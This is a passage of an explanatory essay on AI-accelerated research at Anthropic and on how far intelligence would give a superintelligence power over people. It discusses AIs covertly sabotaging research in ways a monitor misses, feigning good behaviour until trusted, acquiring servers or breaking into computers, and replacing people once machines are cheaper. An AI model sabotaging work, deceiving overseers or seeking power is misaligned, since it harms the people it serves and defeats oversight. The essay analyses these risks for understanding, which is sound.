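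Companies want AI that can improve itself. Anthropic is one of several working towards AI that can do so with little or no human help, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

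In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much AI research and development AI already does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work.

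Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, which it rated on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while Claude completes most of the task. At AL5, the AI would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing, but Anthropic found no work at that level.

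Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this share and that using AI to judge work done by AI carries risks. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because it could lead a quarter of all tasks while people kept the few that mattered most.

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the share as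 about 80%.

AI can now do a good deal of AI research, nobody has solved alignment, and progress has sped up instead of levelling off. This doesn't quite refute Salib, who predicted a plateau only if AIs had a say, because they may have had no say or may not have minded. METR heard that AI was helping mainly as an assistant. People still chose the direction, and they could have chosen to stop. Amodei, for example, called for an industry-wide slowdown while METR was still collecting its data.

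An unwilling AI might resist in secret. Salib suggests that AIs could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, or produce false results. He thinks they might coordinate better than people do, because there could be very few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A monitor like that could catch an agent deleting files, but it would have more trouble catching one that deliberately proposed mediocre ideas. So the agents' honesty and diligence matter even when the motive for the research is entirely human.

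### What a runaway would run short of

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that self-improving superintelligences already existed. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes his example of the chip maker Intel, whose engineers used computers to design faster chips, which gave them faster computers for designing the next ones. Despite this feedback, Intel's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit their progress.

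Intel's example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to run away, but the comparison is imperfect because Intel could not copy its engineers. A company whose researchers are programs can add thousands more as soon as it has the chips to run them.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, takes up a formula from Bostrom for how fast a system's intelligence grows:

dI/dt = O / R

I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that resistance might rise too, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. Intelligence starts at 1, effort always equals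 intelligence, and time is in years.

| Resistance as intelligence grows | Time to double the first time | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (R = 1/I) | 0.5 years | Infinite after one year, so a physical limit must intervene |
| Stays the same (R = 1) | 0.69 years | About 22,000 |
| Rises slowly (R = √I) | 0.83 years | 36 |
| Rises in step (R = I) | 1 year | 11 |

The outcomes after ten years differ greatly between rows, but the first doubling takes between six months and a year in every row. An early measurement as uncertain as METR's therefore can't show which row is closest to reality.

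Benthall also argues that resistance must eventually become very high for an AI that changes only its own code. He considers an agent that makes predictions with Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is how probable the agent thought a hypothesis was before it saw the data D, and P(H|D) is how probable it should think the hypothesis is afterwards. Such an agent can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose one. And it can get better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that an AI can't cause an intelligence explosion by thought alone and would need more hardware and data.

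These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. A program that wastes 99.9% of its computing power could become a thousand times as efficient before it reached the limit of its hardware. An AI's designers can also use their experience with one problem to choose starting assumptions that work well on others. And AI companies can buy more chips and collect more data, so Benthall's conclusion applies mainly to an isolated AI that has only its own code to work with.

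METR's findings suggest that there is still room for better methods. The researchers were confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But that computing power could still have been growing, so the finding doesn't show how fast Anthropic would progress with a fixed supply of chips. The researchers also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. They weren't confident about this, because their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

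Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that its measure might exaggerate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

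In informal polls cited in the report, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. The gap may be due to a bottleneck. Suppose both figures are right, and the rest of the process, apart from the staff's own work, is waiting for experiments and training runs. By the formula for the ten-year drug project, the staff's work originally took up about 55% of the time, so even infinitely productive staff would make the company only about 2.2 times as fast as it was without the model.

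That ceiling depends on polls that METR considered very weak evidence, Infobae reports. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its sample size and framing. People may feel 12 times as productive because AI does many things that they would otherwise have skipped. Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment, just as a better understanding of a disease would make some drug trials unnecessary.

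METR's Thomas Kwa applies similar arithmetic to Anthropic's code output. If writing code used to take half of its researchers' time, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the output. Output rose about eightfold, so the other work can't be a strict bottleneck on code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. More code also may not mean more progress, because researchers might test many more ideas without finding good ones more often.

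Forecasts differ accordingly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and estimated that its research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which now looks too low given METR's estimate. But Todd's method assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. They may well be harder, since McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

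Even if AI did all the research, it would still need chips. In Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only computing power limits the pace. A company that wants a better model will supply that power, but an AI that wanted to improve itself against the company's wishes would have to buy, borrow or steal it, or persuade someone to provide it.

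## How far intelligence turns into power over people

An AI that needs chips, money or permission has to get them from people, who can refuse. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that intelligence helps less in getting people to provide these things than people usually assume when they discuss superintelligence.

Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, and someone replied that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must then be the most intelligent people alive. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

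Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because his authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people accept as legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of power because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think skill at those tasks has much to do with power.

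He thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well a country does, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

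The comparison of correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over millions of people cancels out individual luck, so the correlation across countries would be stronger than the one across individuals even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. Rich countries can also afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Trevithick's engine is better evidence, since other people gained far more from it than he did.

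### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace also doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the ocean. She attributes Bob's power to the discoveries people have made since Alice's time, and to banks, trade and the internet, which let him coordinate with strangers.

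An AI can read much of what people have discovered, so it would not start where Alice did. But Grace points out that a person twice as smart as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to build better weapons than a whole society can.

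Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages, such as money, allies and social standing. By the rough estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many people who get rich through cognitive skill are writers, comedians and actors, who use it to perform for an audience rather than to make decisions.

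### Swedish chief executives, mayors and doctors

Swedish military records can be used to test Patel's guess about height. Sweden used to examine nearly all its young men for military service at about 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) matched the results for 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them had become chief executives.

The men took written tests of cognitive ability. Psychologists also interviewed them and rated their "non-cognitive ability", giving higher marks for persistence, initiative, emotional stability, independence, an outgoing character and willingness to take responsibility. Most of these are aspects of temperament, though the rating probably reflects some social skill too. The table gives the position of the median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) and each trait's weight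 in predicting who becomes a chief executive of any company.

| Trait at 18 | Share of men below the median large-company chief executive | Weight in predicting who becomes a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |

In Swedish business, at least, intelligence matters much more than height, and temperament matters nearly twice as much as intelligence. Fewer than one in five chief executives of large companies there were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

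Politics looks similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests and found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability and members of parliament 0.84. Both groups also had high ratings for leadership. Elected politicians also scored well above their own siblings, so family background doesn't fully explain the difference.

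*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, reproduces cognitive scores for different groups on a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5. Doctors have the highest average score, at 7.4. Academic economists and political scientists come next, with economists at 7, but they have some of the lowest leadership ratings. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees average 6.7 and mayors 6.2, so both groups of leaders score above average but below doctors.

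These studies may overstate the separate effect of temperament. The psychologists had seen each man's test results, so they may have given clever men better ratings.

These three traits also explain little about who becomes a chief executive. About 5% of men had a better combination of them than the median large-company chief executive. About a third of those men worked in management, and there were more than 100 of these managers for every large-company chief executive. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the smartest people don't want the pressure and uncertainty of the top job. That may explain the two-thirds who chose other work, but it is less convincing for the managers, who were already advancing in their companies. Boards had very few posts to fill and had to choose between them.

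### Who does a job well

The evidence on ordinary jobs covers many more occupations than the evidence on competition for leadership. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) makes the strongest case for intelligence. It argues that general mental ability predicts both the rank of a person's occupation and their performance in it better than any other ability, trait or disposition does. At the time, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51.

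Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that such correlations were considerably lower than psychologists had thought, and put the figure for mental ability at 0.31. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why earlier estimates were higher. If a company hires only high scorers, its staff will differ less in ability than its applicants did, which makes ability look less important. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They had taken the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and applied it to studies that tested existing staff, most of whom had not been hired on the basis of the test. The studies of existing staff needed little adjustment and made up about 80% of the total.

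*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of only 0.22 between intelligence and job performance. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in job performance that intelligence accounts for, and that estimate has fallen from 26% to about 5%.

Temperament doesn't predict job performance much better in this research. Sackett and colleagues give correlations of 0.21 for conscientiousness, 0.11 for extraversion, 0.09 for emotional stability and 0.31 for integrity tests. The best single predictor, at 0.42, is an interview in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, and this can pick up knowledge, intelligence and temperament together. Moreover, doing a job well often brings no power.

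### Why these weights don't carry over to machines

People differ little in intelligence compared with the imagined gap between people and a superintelligence. This matters because the correlation between a cause and its effect depends on how much the cause varies. In a room where everyone is between 170 and 172 cm tall, height says almost nothing about who can reach the top shelf. If the spread of intelligence became k times as wide and nothing else changed, a correlation r would become

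k · r / √(1 − r² + k² · r²)

Psychologists use this formula to adjust for a narrow range of ability among staff. Applied to a much wider range, it changes the modern estimate of 0.22 considerably.

| Spread of intelligence | Correlation with performance | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| As among people | 0.22 | 5% |
| Twice as wide | 0.41 | 17% |
| Five times as wide | 0.75 | 56% |
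| Ten times as wide | 0.91 | 84% |

This is the best reason not to take comfort from the human figures, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that temperament and everything else that matters still vary only as much as they do among people. If those also varied ten times as widely among machines, the correlation would go back to 0.22. The second is that each extra unit of intelligence helps as much as the last.

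Selection also makes Patel's observation about powerful people less informative than it seems. Suppose power and intelligence both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is higher than any estimate above except the discarded one. Someone more powerful than 999,999 out of every million people would then, on average, be more intelligent than about 114 out of every 115. Hundreds of thousands of people in a large country would be smarter than that. We should therefore expect the most powerful people not to be the most intelligent, even if intelligence greatly helps people gain power.

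Grace uses chess to answer the claim that people are too similar in ability for human evidence to count. Her rough figures put the best and worst players about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and amateurs between 400 and 2,800 points above random play, so human ability covers a good part of the scale. Computers took about four decades to get from amateur level to beating the world champion in 1997.

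But her comparison is with the part of the scale below human players. Chess programs kept improving after 1997, so the range of human skill did not show how far machines could exceed it. Barak and Edelman note that even the best human can no longer seriously compete with software on an ordinary laptop.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

Some activities leave less room for improvement than chess does. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses. Grace suspects that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as good. In a contest, the benefit of more intelligence depends on the opponent. If a superb AI prosecutor faces a superb AI defence lawyer, the verdicts may be much the same as before.

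Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to have diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the actions of many people over many years are about as hard to predict as the weather. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI. People can check an AI engineer's work when it is finished, but they would have to trust an AI chief executive for years if its plan were too deep for them to follow. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans would work well enough to give the all-AI firm much of an advantage.

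This comparison is useful because it gives the humans AI tools too, as Grace also recommends. But it depends on those tools being nearly as good and doing what the humans want. Barak and Edelman also wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model. AI agents can now work on longer tasks, including software tasks that take them many hours, though this is still far short of a strategy lasting years.

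They also doubt that a superintelligence could talk people into whatever it wanted, remarking that being much smarter than a dog is little help in getting it to part with a bone. People are easier to persuade than dogs, because they can understand an offer or an argument. And to get help, a superintelligence wouldn't have to persuade everyone. If only one person in a thousand would rent it a server without asking questions, and it could hold 10,000 conversations at once, it could expect about ten offers.

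### An AI that is also an organisation

If power comes from many minds working together, an AI has an advantage that no human genius has had. In an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argued that people focus too much on how smart each model will be, and that the larger advantage is companies' ability to copy AIs, merge them, run more of them, replace worse versions with better ones, and distil them (train one model to imitate another). He gave his description of such firms only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) noted that his argument resembles Jones's work on the intelligence of groups.

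A company with an outstanding AI negotiator can send copies of it to a thousand meetings at once if it has enough chips, something no human negotiator could do. The company can also pass on what one copy learns to the others without years of training. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

Grace agrees that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. She thinks it matters how much thinking AIs can do in total, and how much of that goes towards their own goals instead of the tasks people give them. AIs as capable as a million of today's civilisations could probably take over the world, but AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't.

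One reader who replied to Patel's essay argued that scientific ability and power are separate in humans because different people have the understanding each requires. A great physicist may be bad at dealing with people, and a president may not know what physics would let him do. An AI could have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies. This is a good objection for a true superintelligence, which would presumably be better than people at politics too. Patel's argument applies more to the systems companies are building now, which may become superhuman at coding long before they can run a political campaign.

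Whether the copies would act as one organisation depends on what they want. Salib's paperclip-makers each cared about the metal they bent themselves, so copying one of them would produce a rival. Copies that all wanted the same result, whoever achieved it, would have little reason to cheat one another and would need much less of the supervision and bargaining that human organisations rely on. But an employer that caught one copy stealing would have reason to suspect them all, whereas it could catch one human accountant stealing and still keep the others.

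### What other people have to grant

Grace points out that a person's power depends heavily on their place in society, such as having a job, citizenship or public office. AIs may have none of these. If they work without pay, the income from their work goes to their owners, so even very able AIs could make other people powerful without gaining much power themselves. Employers also have a reason to avoid an AI whose values they can't check, even if it would behave well.

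Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human manager is worth £100,000 a year to a company and an AI manager £120,000, but the directors see a 5% chance that the AI will do £600,000 of damage. The AI is then worth £90,000 on average, so they keep the human. If a few years of good behaviour bring the estimated risk down to 1%, the AI is worth £114,000 and they hire it, though its ability hasn't changed. An honest AI could earn this confidence by carrying on as it was, but a dishonest one might also earn it by behaving well until it had the job.

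Barak and Edelman think a sensible board is unlikely to trust an AI chief executive blindly. But a board could end up leaving an AI most of the decisions without trusting it blindly or ever voting to put it in charge. It could let the AI set prices, then budgets, then hiring plans, checking the results each time. Something like this is happening in AI research at Anthropic, where people still supervise Claude but let it lead a growing share of the work.

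Persuasion could help AIs gain power over people faster. In one of Grace's scenarios, AIs have no property, votes or pay, but they speak so movingly about being an oppressed and suffering minority that people are at constant risk of handing them power. People hold back mainly because everyone knows the AIs want power for pointless ends.

An AI could gain power in several ways, which depend to different degrees on its ability, its desire for power and people's consent.

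| Route | What ability contributes | Does the AI have to want power? | What people have to grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Better or cheaper work | Only if it is to keep the money for itself | Pay, and the right to own things |
| Taking over decisions | Good results | No | Authority, perhaps a little at a time |
| Winning support | Social skill | Yes, unless it is acting for someone else | Votes, help or obedience |
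| Breaking into computers | Technical skill | No, if someone orders it or a task seems to need it | Nothing |

Intelligence matters most in the last row, because nobody has to agree. Even there, the outcome depends on the defenders. Barak and Edelman think that people with AI tools could greatly increase the number of computer systems mathematically proven to be secure, which would protect against human attackers too.

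Taking over decisions is the way of gaining power that requires the least ambition. A system like Marvin, with no interest in ruling anyone, could end up running much of an economy because it did each job well and people kept giving it more to do. Its makers might never see it try to gain power, and so have no warning if its goals were slightly wrong.

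## What the comparison with ants shows and where it fails

People who expect a superintelligence to gain overwhelming power often compare humanity's position with that of ants. The physicist Stephen Hawking did so in answers to Reddit readers, which the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but if the project will flood an anthill, "too bad for the ants." In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris said that people sometimes take trouble not to tread on ants but annihilate them "without a qualm" when the ants are in the way of a building. In 2025, Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that people who put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants, just to build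 a skyscraper.

The comparison with ants implies both that a large enough gap in intelligence gives one side complete power over the other and that the powerful side won't care what happens to the weaker one.

### Why people have power over ants

A person can kill an ant mainly because people are much larger, and a cow can do the same by lying on one. Flooding a valley and the anthills in it does take intelligence, but the engineers also rely on centuries of other people's work. Human power over ants is also limited. People can destroy almost any anthill they find, but ants still get into their kitchens.

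Harris argues that speed alone could create an enormous gap between people and machines. Electronic circuits work about a million times as fast as the brain's biochemical ones, so he estimates that a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. That speed would be a huge advantage in mathematics but a smaller one in medicine, where most of the week would be spent waiting for cells to grow.

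In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that Yudkowsky told Klein what a superintelligence would do to people without explaining how anyone would build one. Newport compares him to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The comparison with ants does assume the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people. But Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much more than simple demonstrations, which is no longer true.

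Gorillas make a better comparison than ants for the claim about power, because they are much stronger than people and still depend on them. Notes from the Circus, a newsletter, quotes a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that intelligence explains human power over other animals, and that machines smarter than people could be very powerful relative to them. The newsletter objects that the gorilla comparison evokes helplessness without identifying which of a machine's abilities would make people helpless. The claim also needs an explanation of how those abilities would become power over people who may resist.

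Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human dominance came from groups that accumulated knowledge and technology. Carlsmith adds that this is not much comfort, because AIs could also form groups and invent technology. Chimpanzees and gorillas are good evidence that a difference in mental ability can end in one species controlling another's future, but poor evidence about how much power a further increase would bring, since people already have language, science and weapons.

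### Why people flood anthills

Hawking wrote that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. Tegmark tells almost the same story about a dam in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, and he too attributes the ants' fate to the mismatch between their goals and the manager's. Neither argues that indifference follows from intelligence. Hawking also wrote, in the same set of answers, that an AI designed by people, unlike an evolved animal, could in principle have any goals.

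The comparison can't settle whether goals matter more than intelligence, because it describes a being that is both far more intelligent than ants and indifferent to them. The indifference accounts for much of the harm to the ants. If the manager of the dam cared about ants, the same gap in intelligence would make him very good at protecting anthills.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent superintelligent beings may be to people. People's treatment of animals doesn't follow that rule. The paper mentions that people keep pigs in cramped cages for bacon, but pigs are roughly as clever as dogs, which people keep as pets. A newborn baby can do much less than an adult pig, yet most parents would risk their lives for it. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists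 parents and children, along with humans and animals, among the partial models for how a superintelligence might relate to people.

People also differ in how they treat ants. Some Jain monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid stepping on insects. Carlsmith's *Killing the ants* describes a household that couldn't fully agree on what to do about an infestation. The housemates discussed whether crushing the ants would be kinder than slow poison, and eventually put out poisoned bait. Carlsmith wouldn't crush any ants himself but agreed to the plan, and it troubled him afterwards that he had barely noticed the deaths.

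Hawking's dam has a real counterpart. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The engineers were as intelligent as before, but a law now protected the fish. The following year, Congress exempted the dam from that law and the dam flooded the valley, though biologists had already moved some of the fish to other rivers.

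Both cases suggest that a little concern protects the weak only when protecting them requires little sacrifice. If an anthill's survival is worth £5 to a manager, he will walk round it, but he won't spend £2 million on moving the dam. A superintelligence might have to give up only a tiny share of its resources to spare people. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that had learned to collect all the rest could leave the Earth its share and lose almost nothing. Even slight concern for people could then be enough to save them. A machine with no concern for them would have no reason to give up even that much, and a machine that had only just gained power might want the Earth's resources most, because they were the nearest.

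The comparison with ants shows that a machine could kill people without hating them. It gives no reason to think that a machine would be indifferent to people, because that depends on how the machine got its goals.

### Ants did not build people

Ants had no part in making people, and chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution. People, however, can control many aspects of the process that produces an AI, which Carlsmith's 2022 report gives as an important difference between the chimpanzee and AI cases.

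Suppose ants had bred people for thousands of generations, keeping only those who looked after anthills. Modern engineers might then find it unbearable to flood an anthill. But the ants could have selected only for behaviour they could notice, so they might have ended up either with people who loved anthills or with people who loved the smell of a contented colony and would some day learn to make that smell in a factory. Salib's metal-bending AI has the same kind of flaw, because it learned to care about something that merely accompanied its reward.

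Because people design the machine, they have an influence over it that ants never had over humans, but this does not guarantee the result. They also have to use that influence before the machine becomes too powerful to correct.

### What ants could sell

A powerful AI that didn't care about people might still benefit from trading with them. Grace (2023), who also doubts that individual intelligence brings much power, considers the usual objection, that people don't trade with ants, and asks why they don't.

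Ants do have something to offer people. Grace suggests that they could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, or leave people's houses before anyone went to the effort of killing them. People can kill ants and take the tiny amounts of food they are carrying, but they can't get most of these services by force.

Grace also estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip an animal carcass. If it stripped a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it would move about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning, so the ants would be much cheaper.

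In her view, people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can explain the job to the ants or promise them the sugar, and an ant may also lack the memory to keep a promise. People can talk, remember and keep agreements, so this obstacle wouldn't exist between them and an AI. The two sides also don't need to share all their ideas to make a simple agreement. People would gain a lot just by being able to tell ants, "go over there and we won't kill you".

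Grace concedes that AI will probably at some point be able to do everything people do, and that people would then have less to offer it than ants could offer people. But she doubts that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful.

### From wolf to dog

Communication is not enough to produce trade. People can communicate fairly well with dogs, and dogs understand that a trick earns a biscuit. But nobody negotiates a contract with a dog, and if a dog appears in a successful film, its owner keeps the money. People own dogs and make nearly all the important decisions for them.

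People also turned some wolves into dogs. After these wolves began to live near people, people bred their descendants over thousands of years to be obedient and affectionate, and in some cases to have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. Dogs now far outnumber wolves, and many live comfortably, but a wolf would not have chosen this future. An AI with power over people might similarly find it easier to alter them, through their upbringing or their genes, than to bargain with them. The AI would then have the advantage that people now have as its designers.

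Grace could answer that dogs are poor at bargaining, and that people with language could hold out for better terms. Whether they could depends on what happens when they refuse. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that refusing would give people some bargaining power even against an overwhelmingly strong AI that didn't care about human welfare. He thinks the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape to a rival AI that would take less from them, and that the AI is impatient.

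In one of his models, a single AI has complete power and wants the zinc that people produce. It can take everything at once, but people will then have little reason to produce more. Or it can tax them and leave them enough to make production worthwhile. It will tax them if

δ · (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could take everything from people and get 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, or tax them and get 40 every year. It will tax them if it values a gain next year at least two-thirds as much as the same gain now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan, so he expects it to rule as a "rational autocrat" rather than a plunderer. He warns that making AIs short-sighted for safety could backfire by giving powerful ones a reason to plunder.

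He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take the zinc. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, since the AI can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. An AI that wanted more would have to pay for it in advance.

These arguments require human work to remain worth having. Thompson thinks it could, even if the AI were better at everything, because the AI could leave the mining to people and spend its effort on something more valuable, such as designing tiny machines. This is comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon employs a secretary even if she types faster than he does. But unlike the surgeon, a superintelligence might be able to turn the land, food and energy that keep people alive into machines that did more work than those people.

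Suppose the AI could also remove the people and install machines, at a cost of 100 in the first year, and then collect 60 a year. The table adds this option to Thompson's model, again with invented numbers, and shows the total value of each option to the AI.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
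| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 1,040 |

In Thompson's model, an impatient AI robs people and a moderately patient one taxes them. But once machines can do people's work for less, a very patient AI gets rid of them, because it has time to recover the cost. The patience that Thompson finds reassuring then becomes dangerous. Horses worked for people for thousands of years, but their long usefulness did not protect them once engines replaced them.

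Thompson suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to do less damage, much as residents might pay a factory to pollute less. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them. An AI that respected people's ownership of their land would keep trading with them even when it could profit by replacing them. Without good values, an AI's self-interest can still protect people for a while, but only until it finds a better use for their resources.

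### What people could learn to follow

Ants can't learn what a dam is, and nearly every other human idea is also beyond them, but people might be able to understand anything a superintelligence could think of, given enough time. On this view, the human mind is a general learner. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a computer can, and notes, books and software make up for a poor memory. A superintelligence would think faster and keep more in mind at once, but none of its ideas would be permanently beyond people.

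The argument about procedures is too broad, because it would also apply to very simple devices. They can carry out any computation with unlimited time and memory, but nobody concludes that they could understand a dam. Most people would probably not work out quantum physics on their own even if they lived for a thousand years. People would also find it hard to notice a limit on their own understanding, just as chimpanzees presumably don't know that algebra exists.

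In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers two reasons why the gap might stay small. One is that human intelligence is already close to a maximum, which he finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. The other, which he finds more plausible, is that language, culture and help from AI will let people understand ever more. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He observes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

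People can sometimes use tools to verify reasoning they can't follow. For example, if a computer checks every line of a proof, mathematicians can trust the result even when none of them understands the whole argument. But this works only because they have already stated precisely what they want to prove, and nobody can state precisely what would be good for humanity.

People's general ability to learn would do little to stop a superintelligence from overpowering them. A medieval lord could have learned how gunpowder works, but not in time to stop cannon from breaking down his walls. The ability to learn matters much more if the superintelligence wants to help, because people then have to tell it what they want.

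### Humans who serve the ants

Conitzer reverses the usual comparison by supposing that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves would understand it. He then writes short memoirs by these humans. He is interested in whether the ants would be pleased with the result, so he does not explain how they could have achieved it.

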